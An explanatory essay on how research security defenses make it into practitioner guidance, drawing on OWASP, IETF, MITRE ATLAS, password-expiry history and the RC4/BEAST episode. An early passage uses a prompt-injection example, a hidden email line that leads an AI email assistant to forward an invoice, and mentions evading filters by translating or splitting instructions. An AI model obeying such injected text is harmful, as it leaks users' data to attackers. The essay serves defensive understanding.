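# When a Research Safety Technique Should Be Written into Practitioner Guidance

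## How security guidance is written and how strongly it recommends

Security guidance is any document that tells practitioners which defenses to use, from a volunteer-maintained page of advice to a government standard. Most software developers are not security specialists and will never read the research on a given attack. They follow guidance instead, as do many of the auditors and customers who check their work. A defense included in a widely used document can therefore end up in thousands of systems whose builders never looked at the evidence for it.

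Much of what guidance recommends began as research, so someone has to decide when a technique from a paper is ready to recommend. Suppose someone writing a cheat sheet, a short practical guide to one security topic, finds a promising paper on a new defense. The writer can leave the technique out, list it as an extra layer, or call it a primary defense, which means that it suffices by itself against a named attack. Any of these choices can be a mistake. Developers who read "primary defense" may build nothing else, and if the technique fails, they have no other protection against that attack. If the writer leaves out a technique that works, developers keep using something weaker. Extra layers cost money and block legitimate users, and readers do not always notice that a technique is labeled as one.

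### Who writes guidance and who approves it

Volunteers write the least formal guidance. The best-known examples in web security come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation whose Cheat Sheet Series covers topics such as password storage and authentication. OWASP says two project leaders and a core team of two run the series. Volunteers do much of the writing. A sister project, the OWASP AI Exchange, covers threats to AI systems and lists 83 contributors from 25 countries.

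Catalogs list attacks and mitigations, which are measures that make an attack harder or less harmful. MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, publishes an AI catalog called ATLAS. Anyone can propose an entry, and MITRE decides what to include. Much of the material comes from outside MITRE. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for work that produced more than 45 new attack techniques and more than 10 new mitigations. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

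Government agencies write guidelines too. In the United States the main source is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which usually publishes a draft for comment and then approves the final text itself. Its documents are advice for most readers, but US federal agencies must follow some of them. Formal standards bodies work more slowly and by consensus. At ISO, for instance, national delegations vote on international standards, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) follows a written procedure with set stages. Binding rules come from legislatures and regulators.

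These kinds of document influence one another. The European Union's AI Act, a law, leaves much of its technical detail to standards, and more than a dozen contributors to the OWASP AI Exchange list a review of an AI Act standard in summer 2026 among their contributions. Guidance that a volunteer drafts for a website may therefore help shape a legal duty.

### The vocabulary of attacks and tests

Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a language model, and the assistant can read the user's inbox, search files and send replies. The assistant is an agent, a language model that acts through tools. An attacker emails the user a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it. This is prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source makes the model follow the attacker's instructions.

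In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, perhaps by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. Usage is looser than these definitions. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* describes prompt injection as "Manipulating behaviour of GenAI systems", which is broad enough to cover both. The distinction matters because a defense may help with only one of them. For example, requiring the assistant to ask before it sends mail to a new address makes the invoice safer but doesn't make the model any less likely to write malware.

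A threat model describes what the attacker knows and controls, and what resources they have. For the email assistant, it might be that the attacker can send any number of messages, cannot see the company's code, and will give up after a day. If one of these assumptions changes, the same defense may fail. For example, the July 2026 edition of the catalog, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has an entry on capping how many requests a user may send to an AI service. Caps make an attack that needs many tries harder, but MITRE warns that they may not stop one that needs few requests, or one carried out offline on a copy of the model.

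Now the company adds a filter that scans incoming mail for injected instructions. An engineer tests it with 100 known injection messages from a public collection, and two succeed, for an attack success rate of 2 percent. This is a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defense. Next the company hires someone who knows how the filter works to rewrite the messages until they pass, for example by translating them or splitting the instruction across two emails. These are adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or tuned against a particular defense. Their success rate might still be 2 percent or it might be 80, and the static result does not help much in predicting which.

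Attack success rate is ambiguous because researchers sometimes count attempts and sometimes count test cases. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, an attacker who may try *n* times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 percent, that probability is about 87 percent for 100 tries and about 18 percent for 10. The same filter can therefore have a reported attack success rate of 2 percent per attempt or 87 percent per targeted inbox. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure will usually succeed more often than the formula implies.

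Defenses also produce false positives, which are legitimate requests that they block. If the filter wrongly stops 1 percent of ordinary mail, a user who receives 100 messages a day loses about one real message every day and will probably switch the filter off. Laboratory tests tend to miss such problems. They show up in the deployment record, which is what people have learned about a defense from its use in real systems, including failures, breakage and cost.

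OWASP's *Cheat Sheet Writing Guide* illustrates a primary defense with a model recommendation on storing passwords. The recommendation is to use a dedicated password-hashing algorithm such as Argon2id, bcrypt or scrypt, and never a general-purpose hash function such as SHA-256. (Hashing turns a password into a string from which an attacker who steals the database cannot easily recover the password.) The wording is unconditional and offers no second mechanism in case the first fails. However, it also advises developers to store the algorithm's name next to each hash, so that if the choice later proves wrong, they can move to a better algorithm without invalidating everyone's password.

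Defense in depth means using several defenses together. The email company would be doing this if it filtered incoming mail and also required confirmation before the assistant sent anything. When a guidance document lists a technique only under this label, the technique is an extra layer that developers should not rely on alone. MITRE effectively treats written instructions to a model, such as telling it to treat retrieved text as untrusted, as an extra layer. Its entry recommends the instructions and adds that they are most effective alongside separate controls that check inputs, outputs and tool use.

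### How a technique gets into an OWASP cheat sheet

Under OWASP's *Contributing Guide*, a contributor who wants to add a cheat sheet or substantively change an existing one first opens an issue (a public discussion thread on the code-hosting site GitHub) using a proposal template, then waits for discussion and approval. The contributor then writes the text in a private copy of the project's files and submits a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge it into the official version. Fixes for typos and broken links can go straight to a pull request. A volunteer who takes on an issue but submits nothing within a month loses it.

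The current guide does not name the people who approve a proposal. In an older version, OWASP gave that decision to the project leaders, and they probably still make it, since the team has four people. Automated checks look for formatting errors and dead links.

Under the content rules, authors write for a developer who builds software daily and knows little about security. They should recommend practices that most developers can feasibly follow, even if better ones exist. Practical advice comes before theory, and academic discussion generally belongs behind a link. Authors should also be opinionated because, according to OWASP, "Developers want to know what to do, not evaluate trade-offs themselves". The writing guide identifies listing options without recommending one as a common mistake.

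The writing guide's only rule on evidence is that authoritative references should support statements "where possible". Its examples of such references are internet standards documents, NIST publications, OWASP's own standards and other cheat sheets. The rule concerns the standing of the source, so an author can satisfy it without knowing what tests anyone ran. The guide's sample citation supports the advice on Argon2id with links to OWASP's own password storage cheat sheet and to NIST. MITRE in turn cites an OWASP cheat sheet in an ATLAS entry on poisoned responses from an agent's tools. None of this is improper, and the advice on Argon2id is sound, but when guidance cites other guidance, two or three references may rest on a single test or on no test at all.

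Neither OWASP guide requires testing a defense against adaptive attacks or showing a deployment record. The pull request form comes closest, since it has contributors confirm that they verified the effectiveness of what they propose. It does not specify how to verify this, so the engineer with the 100 recorded emails could honestly tick that box.

*Add comprehensive cheat sheet creation guide (GUIDELINE.md)*, contributed by Shah, gave the series its first writing guide. In its change history, one step removed "maintenance and peer review sections" to streamline the text, and a later one simplified it further after reviewers' comments. We should not read much into these cuts, since the maintainers do review pull requests and a long rulebook drives volunteers away. But as a result, nobody wrote down what a reviewer should look for when the proposed defense is new.

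OWASP's *General Disclaimer* warns readers that "nothing found here has necessarily been reviewed by professionals" with the relevant expertise. That text describes a wiki that anyone can edit, so it understates how much review the cheat sheets get. They moved to GitHub in 2019 and now change only when a maintainer accepts the edit. Few developers who follow a cheat sheet will have read the disclaimer.

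Together, the rules screen a technique for ease of adoption and hardly at all for strength under attack. The feasibility rule keeps out defenses that would require a developer to redesign an application or hire a specialist, and OWASP asks anyone who recommends something demanding to say so and offer a simpler alternative. With a new kind of attack, this could skew the advice, because a filter that takes an afternoon to install passes the feasibility test much more easily than a change of architecture, regardless of which works better. The instruction to be opinionated pushes in the same direction, because an accurate caveat such as "add this, but we do not yet know how it holds up" fits the house style badly. OWASP's cheat sheet on prompt injection belongs to this series. So does the one on cross-site request forgery (an attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send requests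 to another site), where contributors disagreed at length over whether a newer defense deserved the primary label.

### Maturity levels and requirement words in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards in documents known as RFCs, has assigned maturity levels to its specifications for decades. *Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026; Bradner, 1996) defined three: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Internet Standard. In 2011, RFC 6410 reduced them to two by dropping Draft Standard. A consolidated text that would replace both documents was nearly finished by July 2026, when the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* shows it in last call, the final round of comments within its working group.

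The June version of that draft, *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), describes how a specification becomes an Internet Standard. The specification first circulates as a draft for at least two weeks. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior IETF members, then invites comments from everyone and decides whether to make it a Proposed Standard. A Proposed Standard should have a stable, well-reviewed design with no known technical omissions, but usually nobody needs to have built or run it. It stays at that level for at least six months. To become an Internet Standard, it needs at least two independent implementations that work with each other, along with "widespread deployment and successful operational experience". It must also have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that add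 a lot of complexity. The committee calls for comments again, for at least four weeks, before it decides.

Under a rule like this, one research group's prototype would not be enough for the cheat sheet author's paper to qualify. Someone else would have to implement the technique from its description and run it for real users.

The scheme has two limitations that matter to anyone considering copying it. When the IETF cut the levels to two, it noted that the vast majority of its standards-track documents stay at Proposed Standard, so much of what engineers call an internet standard sits at the level that requires no operational experience. The higher grade is also less informative than it might be, since its absence could mean that a specification failed or merely that nobody filed the paperwork.

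The IETF's maturity criteria cover whether systems work together and do not include resistance to attack. Salz and Bradner's draft still illustrates "Recommended" with TELNET, which it says all systems that would benefit from remote access should implement. TELNET did very well by the IETF's criteria, but it sends passwords across the network unencrypted, and security guidance has advised against it for many years.

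The labels outside the main track may be the most useful part of the scheme for a guidance author. The IETF can publish a specification as Experimental, which records it as research without recommending it. Such a specification should generally be used only by people involved in the experiment. The IETF can also move a specification to Historic, with the same public notice and comment period as for a promotion. OWASP's two guides have no equivalent labels, so an author can word a paragraph cautiously or delete it later, but has no standard way to mark a technique as promising and under test, or as formerly recommended.

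A specification's maturity is separate from how strongly it obliges readers to follow it. The IETF uses a fixed vocabulary for obligation, defined in RFC 2119 (1997). MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to depart from the advice in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks something optional. For the email assistant, a standard might specify that the assistant MUST ask the user before sending mail to a new address, SHOULD log every action it takes, and MAY show a risk score beside each message.

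Many other documents have borrowed these words. For example, a program that awards badges to well-run open-source projects has a criterion that a project's contribution instructions MUST include the requirements for acceptable contributions. In its entry for a separate publication, the Developer Guide, OWASP responds to this criterion by pointing to its contributing guidelines and to the linter, spellchecker and link checker that every pull request goes through. MUST defines how far a reader may depart from an instruction, but not how well justified the instruction is, and a committee can use it even for a defense that nobody has tried to break.

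### What MITRE ATLAS grades

ATLAS does have an evidence scale. MITRE added a "Technique Maturity" field to its data in September 2025, and *Updates* (2025) defines three values. An attack technique is Feasible if someone has shown it to work in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by people the defender has engaged) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. It is Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A filter on the website now lets readers separate what Cunningham and Dotter call "emerging versus mature threats".

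The grades can help a security team with a limited budget decide what to address first. In the July 2026 data, publishing poisoned AI models for others to download is graded Realized, while publishing poisoned datasets is only Demonstrated. Planting instructions in the responses of an agent's tools, an entry added that month, is graded Feasible.

The maturity scale covers only attacks. The entries for mitigations M0000 to M0030 in the same file give the phase of a system's life in which each one applies and a broad category such as "Policy" or "Technical - AI", but no maturity grade. These fields therefore don't show whether the defense listed against an attack has ever been used outside the laboratory, as the scale does for the attack itself.

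Part of the reason may be that defenses are harder to grade. A single success shows that an attack works, but a defense has to hold against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A good result in a paper is therefore weaker evidence for a defense, and the grade would need revising whenever someone found a way through. A similar scale could still separate defenses that have passed only static tests from those that have withstood adaptive attacks, and both from those with a deployment record.

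Without one, entries of very different quality appear together. M0003, on hardening models that classify or predict, lists adversarial training (training a model on examples of attacks) next to defensive distillation, a technique that researchers had broken by 2017. MITRE revised the entry in July 2026 and kept both, with no references for either. M0020, on guardrails for generative AI, recommends filters, classifiers and checks on tool calls, and advises readers to keep testing and updating them. Its four references are an OWASP list and three pages from companies that sell or supply such products. M0010, on cleaning up inputs before they reach a model, advises readers to evaluate these methods against adaptive adversaries who take the cleaning step into account. MITRE leaves that test to the reader, and all the other entries could use the same instruction.

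## Regular password changes: a rule adopted without evidence

For decades, many employers and universities made people choose a new password every few months. The main argument for this is that a scheduled change locks out a thief who has copied the old password, even if the owner never noticed the theft. If everyone changes passwords every 90 days and the theft happens at a random point in that period, the stolen copy works for 45 days on average instead of indefinitely. Scheduled changes don't stop a thief who does all the damage on the first day, but they should hinder one who wants to read someone's mail for a year.

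The protection that regular password changes give against someone who has stolen a password depends on what people choose as their next one. The practice goes back at least to a 1985 US Department of Defense guideline, but the first known measurement of whether it locks attackers out came in 2010, six years after NIST had used scheduled changes in the worked examples of a very influential guideline.

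### What NIST wrote and what readers took from it

That document was NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Special Publication 800-63). Journalists usually date it to 2003, and its lead author, Bill Burr, may well have written the password appendix then. The public draft, Burr, Polk and Dodson's *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication*, is dated January 2004, and the first final version followed in June.

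NIST set a limit on the chance of guessing a password, not a period after which it expired. At the second of NIST's four assurance levels, the highest a password could reach by itself, an online attacker who knew only the username could have at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of guessing the password over its lifetime. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) explained the requirement to government readers in the same terms.

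To help designers meet the limit, the appendix gave a method for estimating a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. A freely chosen eight-character password counted as 18 bits, or 24 if it was checked against a dictionary of common choices, or 30 if capitals and symbols were also required.

The words "over its lifetime" led to scheduled changes, because a shorter lifetime gives an attacker fewer guesses at each password. In one example, a system has 30-bit passwords, locks an account for 24 hours after six failed attempts, and makes users change passwords every two years. An attacker gets 4,380 guesses in those two years, far below the limit of about 65,000. Users could have kept the same password for almost 30 years before an attacker reached that limit. The other example with scheduled changes requires them every ten years, and the appendix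 has no 90-day rule.

Many readers remembered the document as stricter than it was. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) said in Fortune that it had recommended a change every 90 days. *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, from the professional association ISACA, described NIST's earlier guidelines as advocating "regular password resets". The 90-day figure must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from organizations' existing habits. But a government document had shown complexity rules and scheduled changes together in a model system, and that was probably enough for people writing a company policy to require both.

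The guideline became a standard reference for federal agencies, universities and large companies, according to *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip*, McMillan's (2017) Wall Street Journal interview with Burr. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, also had a 90-day rule, but it is unclear how much NIST influenced it.

Burr, who had retired by then, told McMillan, "Much of what I did I now regret." He had wanted to base the advice on real passwords and had asked NIST's network administrators to let him see theirs. They refused on privacy grounds and, he said, were appalled that he had asked. He was also under pressure to publish quickly, so he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s. McMillan does not name the paper, though the Defense Department's guideline is an obvious candidate.

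NIST had acknowledged most of this in the appendix. It said it had little data on the passwords people choose, and it called its estimates a "very rough rule of thumb". It predicted that people would get around complexity rules by putting a capital at the start and a symbol at the end, or by writing "$" for "s", though it still credited such rules with a modest benefit. It seems that none of these caveats were passed on with the advice, which is a good reason not to rely on a caveat in an appendix to protect readers who will only see a company policy based on the guidance.

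### How little expiry gains against guessing

An attacker may be trying to guess a password or may already have it. In *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) analyzed the first case and concluded that scheduled changes have a minor benefit at best.

We can see why from a short calculation that favors the rule by assuming every new password is random and unrelated to the last. Suppose the attacker can try a fraction *f* of all possible passwords in a year. If the password never changes, the chance of success is *f*. If the user goes through *k* passwords in the year, the attacker can try a fraction *f*/*k* against each, and the chance of guessing at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*/*k*)ᵏ.

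An attacker who can try every possible password in a year is certain to guess one that never changes. Quarterly changes reduce the attacker's chance of success to about 68 percent, and daily changes would reduce it only to about 63 percent. For a slower attacker, who can try 1 percent of the possibilities in a year, quarterly changes reduce the chance from 1 percent to 0.996 percent. After each change, the attacker can keep guessing and loses only the ability to rule out passwords already tried.

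NIST's measure hid this because it limited guesses over the life of a password. A designer could meet the guideline more easily by shortening that life, while leaving users almost exactly as exposed over ten years as before.

### Testing the rule on real passwords

The calculation covers only whether an attacker ever gets in. The better argument for expiry is that it locks out a thief who already has a password. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this argument at the University of North Carolina, where people had to change their passwords every three months. New passwords needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a special character, and nobody could reuse one within a year.

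The university gave the researchers 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, used between 2004 and 2009 for things like email and payroll. The researchers recovered 31,075 of the passwords. That left 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced.

They then simulated an attacker who knows an old password and tries to guess a later one for the same account. The attacker makes small edits to the old password, such as changing the first 1 to a 2, doubling an exclamation mark or capitalizing a letter, and may combine several edits. The order of the guesses matters a lot, so the researchers worked out an efficient order from four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process with a different fifth each time until they had tested every account.

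By applying up to three edits from a list of 534 to an earlier password, the researchers found the later one in 41 percent of accounts. Each success took under three seconds of computing on average. This was an offline attack, in which nothing limits the number of guesses, as when someone has a copy of an encrypted file. Against a login page that allows only five guesses, a simpler version succeeded in 13 percent of accounts, and with ten guesses it succeeded in 18 percent. (The often-cited 17 percent is for an attack that needed fewer than five guesses on average in the accounts it broke.) Among people who had already replaced one password with this sort of edit, the offline attack succeeded 63 percent of the time.

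Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, later used the study to argue against forced password changes. Her examples include "tarheels#1" becoming "tArheels#1" and then "taRheels#1" (Schneier on Security, *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*).

Stronger passwords did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by password strength, using NIST's estimation method. The offline attack broke 54 percent of accounts in the weakest fifth, 22 percent in the next, and between 40 and 44 percent in each of the three strongest. They suggested that people who had worked hard on one good password may have been unwilling to invent another from scratch, though they had no direct evidence for this.

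This was an adaptive attack on the rule because it exploited how people respond when told to change their passwords. Thinking of it required no advanced mathematics. In a survey published in 1999, which the researchers cite, half the respondents said they linked their passwords through a common element, and some just increased a number, going from name1 to name2.

However, the results are less damning than they often sound. The offline attack failed in 59 percent of accounts, and five guesses at a login page failed in 87 percent, so changing the password did lock out many attackers who had only the old one. The sample also leaned toward guessable passwords, because the researchers could study only accounts in which they had cracked one. If the attack had failed in every account they left out, the offline success rate would fall from 41 percent to about 31 percent. On the other hand, their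 list of edits was incomplete, and a better list would have found more passwords.

Changing a stolen password may not keep the thief out. When NIST's proposed reversal became public, a reader replying to Porter (2017), in *Wait What?*, pointed out that intruders usually install a back door first, and that a program recording keystrokes will capture the new password as soon as the user types it.

Zhang and colleagues could not say whether forced changes make people choose weaker passwords in the first place, because they had no comparable data from a system without them. Later evidence is mixed. Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues (2018), in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, surveyed people about their workplace passwords. Those who had to change them did not report habits that would seriously weaken security, but their new passwords did not seem any stronger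 than the old ones. Self-reports are weaker evidence than real password histories, but there is still better evidence that expiry achieves little than that it does harm.

### From SHOULD NOT to SHALL NOT

The British government published new password guidance in 2015. Its National Cyber Security Centre took over the guidance after opening the following year. NIST took largely the same approach in 2017, according to the University College London security blog Bentham's Gaze. Paul Grassi, who led the rewrite at NIST, told McMillan that his group had expected a light edit and "ended up starting from scratch".

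In the June 2017 version of its guidance, NIST told organizations that they "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)", but still required them to force a change if there was evidence that the password had been compromised. NIST explained in its FAQ on *NIST Special Publication 800-63* that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and that they tend to replace them by making a predictable edit, such as increasing a number. The second reason is essentially what the North Carolina study found, but there is much less evidence for the first.

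NIST's earlier wording, SHOULD NOT, allowed exceptions. The fourth revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) states that organizations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", though they must still force a change when there is evidence of compromise. The revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, by NIST's count. Yet the *Change Log* for the volume that covers passwords does not mention the move from SHOULD NOT to SHALL NOT, so a security manager who checked only the log would have missed it.

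The new rules also add requirements. Organizations must compare new passwords with a list of common and compromised ones, limit failed logins, and require at least 15 characters for any password used without a second factor. An organization that stops scheduled changes and does none of this may well end up worse off. Forcing a change after a compromise works only if somebody notices the compromise, whereas scheduled changes had at least some effect on unnoticed thefts.

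### Where the time went

The first test of the rule came 25 years after the Defense Department's guideline. NIST reversed its advice seven years later and prohibited the requirement outright eight years after that.

The first delay is the hardest to excuse, though Burr can be excused because he asked for data and could not get any. A system that stops people from reusing old passwords normally has to keep hashes of them, so organizations that enforced the rule strictly were also collecting the material to test it. The North Carolina researchers had access to such material, which Burr lacked. Their university gave them hashes from closed accounts, without usernames and under a confidentiality agreement, and they did the cracking on two isolated computers. NIST could perhaps have arranged something similar in 2004, or at least marked the advice as untested and asked others to test it. Grassi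 was kinder, telling McMillan that Burr had written a security document that "held up for 10 to 15 years".

Practice has changed more slowly than NIST's guidance. In May 2017, another reader replying to Porter noted that PCI DSS still required a password change every 90 days on systems that could affect the security of card data. A company that took card payments could therefore agree with NIST and still have to enforce the old rule on those systems. In Japan, the security company Trend Micro suggested in *結局、パスワードの定期的な変更は必要なのか?* (2024) ("Are regular password changes necessary after all?") that many organizations still ran 90-day schedules seven years after NIST had advised against them, though this was an impression rather than a count.

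Some of the people in charge of these systems did not know that the advice had changed. In September 2024, Matt Hickford wrote in a public comment to NIST, *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, on the draft of the fourth revision that many security professionals he had worked with "still think NIST recommends password expiration as in the 2000s". This is one person's experience, but other reactions to the draft fit it. The blog post *NIST SP800-63B-4 2pd password standards have been followed since 2017* set out to correct people who treated the advice against regular changes as new.

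Habib and colleagues found something similar among ordinary users, who overwhelmingly said that changing passwords regularly was important for security. The researchers concluded that people absorb advice they hear repeatedly, even when little evidence supports it. Hickford thought plainer wording would help and asked NIST to add the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire," but NIST left it out of the final text.

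## RC4 and SHA-1: relying on old cryptography for too long

Scheduled password changes never had much evidence behind them. Advice on cryptography more often starts out well founded but stays in use too long, because attacks on an algorithm improve while thousands of systems keep running it. The cipher RC4 and the hash function SHA-1 both remained standard choices for years after researchers found flaws in them. RC4 even gained users during that time, because in 2011 security specialists told websites to switch to it as a quick defense against an attack on other ciphers.

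### How the BEAST attack worked

TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic. In September 2011, Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated BEAST, an attack on TLS 1.0, the version most of the web then used. Someone on the same wireless network as the victim could use it to steal a cookie, the short string that keeps a user logged in to a site.

TLS 1.0 normally used a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, often of 16 bytes. To keep identical blocks from looking identical once encrypted, it first combined each block with the previous encrypted block using XOR. XOR, written ⊕, cancels out when applied twice with the same value. The first block of each message needed a starting value instead, and TLS 1.0 used the last encrypted block of the previous message, which anyone watching the connection could see.

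The attacker sees *E*(*p* ⊕ *C′*), where *p* is the secret block, *C′* is the encrypted block before it, and *E* is the encryption operation. To test a guess *g*, the attacker notes the next starting value, *x*, and gets the victim's browser to send the block *g* ⊕ *C′* ⊕ *x*. The browser XORs this block with *x*, which cancels the *x* already in it, and transmits *E*(*g* ⊕ *C′*). If this matches *E*(*p* ⊕ *C′*), the guess was right. Wei Dai and Gregory Bard had both worked out versions of this test before, according to the Tor Project's *Tor and the BEAST SSL attack*.

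Guessing 16 unknown bytes at once would be hopeless, so Duong and Rizzo shifted the cookie's position to leave only one unknown byte in each block. Each byte then takes at most 256 guesses, and a 16-byte cookie at most 4,096. They also needed code in the victim's browser to send the guesses, and they showed that the Java plug-in could do this.

### Why websites switched to RC4

RC4 is a stream cipher from 1987. It generates a long sequence of random-looking bytes, the keystream, and XORs it with the message. It doesn't chain blocks together, so BEAST doesn't work against it. A website operator could switch to RC4 by changing a few lines of server configuration.

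Ristic (2011), in *Mitigating the BEAST attack on TLS*, called prioritizing RC4 "the only reliable way to defend against BEAST". His opinion mattered because he worked on SSL Labs, a service from the security company Qualys that grades websites on their encryption. Cloudflare (2014), which runs web infrastructure for many companies, later acknowledged giving the same advice.

Cryptographers already knew that RC4's keystream was not quite random. In 2001, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir had shown that its second byte is zero about one time in 128, instead of the expected one in 256. XOR with zero leaves a message byte unchanged, so if the same message is sent many times under different keys, the most common second byte in the encrypted copies is the second byte of the message.

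Ristic mentioned that some people disliked RC4, but he saw "little to no evidence that it is insecure" when used in TLS. That was a fair description of the literature, but nobody had properly explored how an attacker might exploit RC4's known flaws in TLS, so the lack of evidence was not very reassuring.

### How much traffic it took to break RC4

*On the Security of RC4 in TLS and WPA* (AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of 16 billion connections in which RC4 protected about half of the traffic. It also shows how to recover some of the data encrypted with RC4.

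In their more flexible attack, malicious JavaScript makes the victim's browser send the same cookie repeatedly, much as in BEAST, while the attacker records the encrypted traffic. The attack works because certain pairs of neighboring keystream bytes occur slightly more or less often than they should. With 13 × 2³⁰ (about 14 billion) encryptions of a 16-byte cookie, the researchers recovered the whole cookie in all 128 simulated trials. Their test browser could send the cookie 6 million times an hour, so they estimated the attack would take around 2,000 hours, or nearly three months.

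Their other attack worked only on data near the start of each connection. With 2²⁶ connections (about 67 million), it recovered each of the first 40 bytes of application data more than half the time, but browsers rarely put a cookie that early.

AlFardan and colleagues did not yet consider either attack a practical threat, but they recommended abandoning RC4 because they expected others to improve on their work, which they described as "not particularly deep, nor sophisticated". The biases in pairs of bytes had been in print since 2000, so someone could probably have run a similar test before recommending RC4 to the whole web.

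The improvements came within two years. Vanhoef and Piessens (2015), in *All Your Biases Belong to Us*, recovered a cookie 94 percent of the time from about 1.2 billion (9 × 2²⁷) encryptions, which they could collect in 75 hours. A demonstration against a real browser took 52 hours, according to their website, RC4 NOMORE. Garman, Paterson and van der Merwe (2015), in *Attacks Only Get Better*, targeted passwords. They needed about 67 million encryptions, which they estimated would take around 300 hours to collect. With five login attempts, they expected to recover a six-character password 44.5 percent of the time.

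The IETF had already prohibited RC4 by then. Under RFC 7465, *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015), browsers MUST NOT offer RC4 and servers MUST NOT select it. The IETF published this standard in February, six months before the two new attacks appeared at a conference. It relied on the 2013 figures and did not wait for anyone to steal a real user's cookie.

Garman and colleagues report that RC4 still accounted for about 30 percent of TLS connections in March 2015. That September, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop it in early 2016 (Microsoft, 2015). Microsoft then postponed its change after hearing from customers (Microsoft, 2016). RC4's share had fallen below 1 percent by October 2017, four and a half years after the first attack on its use in TLS.

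### What the better advice would have been

Upgrading to TLS 1.1, the obvious alternative in 2011, would not have helped, even though that version had fixed the flaw that BEAST used five years earlier. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, explained why in ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011). Common TLS libraries still lacked version 1.1. Even when both sides supported it, a browser would retry a failed connection with an older version, because some faulty servers could not handle newer ones. An attacker could deliberately cause a failure to force the browser back to the old protocol. The following year, ImperialViolet (2012) cited an estimate that 2 percent of HTTPS servers failed when a browser offered TLS 1.1 and 3 percent when it offered TLS 1.2. A browser that refused to fall back would have cut its users off from those sites.

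The other option was to fix the browsers. A browser can protect TLS 1.0 from BEAST by sending some other encrypted data first, so that the attacker cannot predict the starting value. An early version of the fix sent an empty message, which many servers wrongly treated as the end of the connection. Chrome tried the fix again in 2011, after Duong and Rizzo got in touch, but had to remove it because it still broke too many sites.

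A variant called 1/n−1 record splitting sends the first byte of a message by itself and then the rest. This also broke logins at several large sites, and Chrome withdrew it after a couple of days. Langley and a colleague spent a lot of time emailing and phoning the owners of broken sites. The sites repaired their software, and the next version of Chrome kept the fix. ImperialViolet's *BEAST followup* (2012) reports that Microsoft released the same fix in January 2012 and that Firefox was due to follow within weeks.

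So a fix that looked infeasible in September 2011 was running in two major browsers less than four months later. Ristic had predicted in his October post that browser makers would largely solve the problem. His advice to use RC4 seems defensible for that autumn, when researchers had demonstrated BEAST but no working attack on RC4 in TLS, but it was much harder to defend a year later.

It lasted because of Apple, which had not switched on the fix in Safari. In March 2013, Ristic found that 18 percent of connections to SSL Labs were still vulnerable to BEAST. Early that year, SSL Labs had started to penalize sites that did not use the RC4 workaround, weeks before the new attacks on RC4 became public. In Qualys' *RC4 in TLS is Broken* (2013), Ristic accepted that public websites had no fully safe setting, because the strongest ciphers required TLS 1.2 and few browsers supported it.

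One reader's site dropped from an A to a B after he disabled RC4. Another argued that the penalty discouraged people from leaving a cipher that Qualys had just called broken, and that protecting up-to-date browsers was better even if it left older Apple ones slightly worse off. Ristic thought it was a close call. He replied that neither attack was likely in practice and that he saw little sense in removing one weakness by introducing another. In September he tested the browsers himself, concluded that the route BEAST had used was closed, and removed the penalty. Qualys' *Is BEAST Still a Threat?* (2013) gives the reason that probably should have decided the matter in March: RC4's weakness affected everyone and had no fix, while BEAST affected a shrinking group. Mozilla's *Security/Server Side TLS*, a guide for people who run servers, gives much the same reason for preferring AES, a block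 cipher, to RC4.

Meanwhile, others had turned the workaround into a requirement. Readers of Ristic's 2011 post reported that companies checking compliance with the payment card standard failed servers that allowed any of the affected block ciphers, even if the server preferred RC4. Some scanners also flagged mail servers, although nobody had shown how to use BEAST against mail. US government systems could not follow the advice because the federal standard for cryptographic modules does not permit RC4.

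### The slow retirement of SHA-1

SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a 160-bit hash. To create a digital signature, the signer signs this hash instead of the whole file. If an attacker can find a collision, which is two files with the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. The attacker might get a certificate authority to sign a harmless certificate and then attach the signature to a fake one for a bank.

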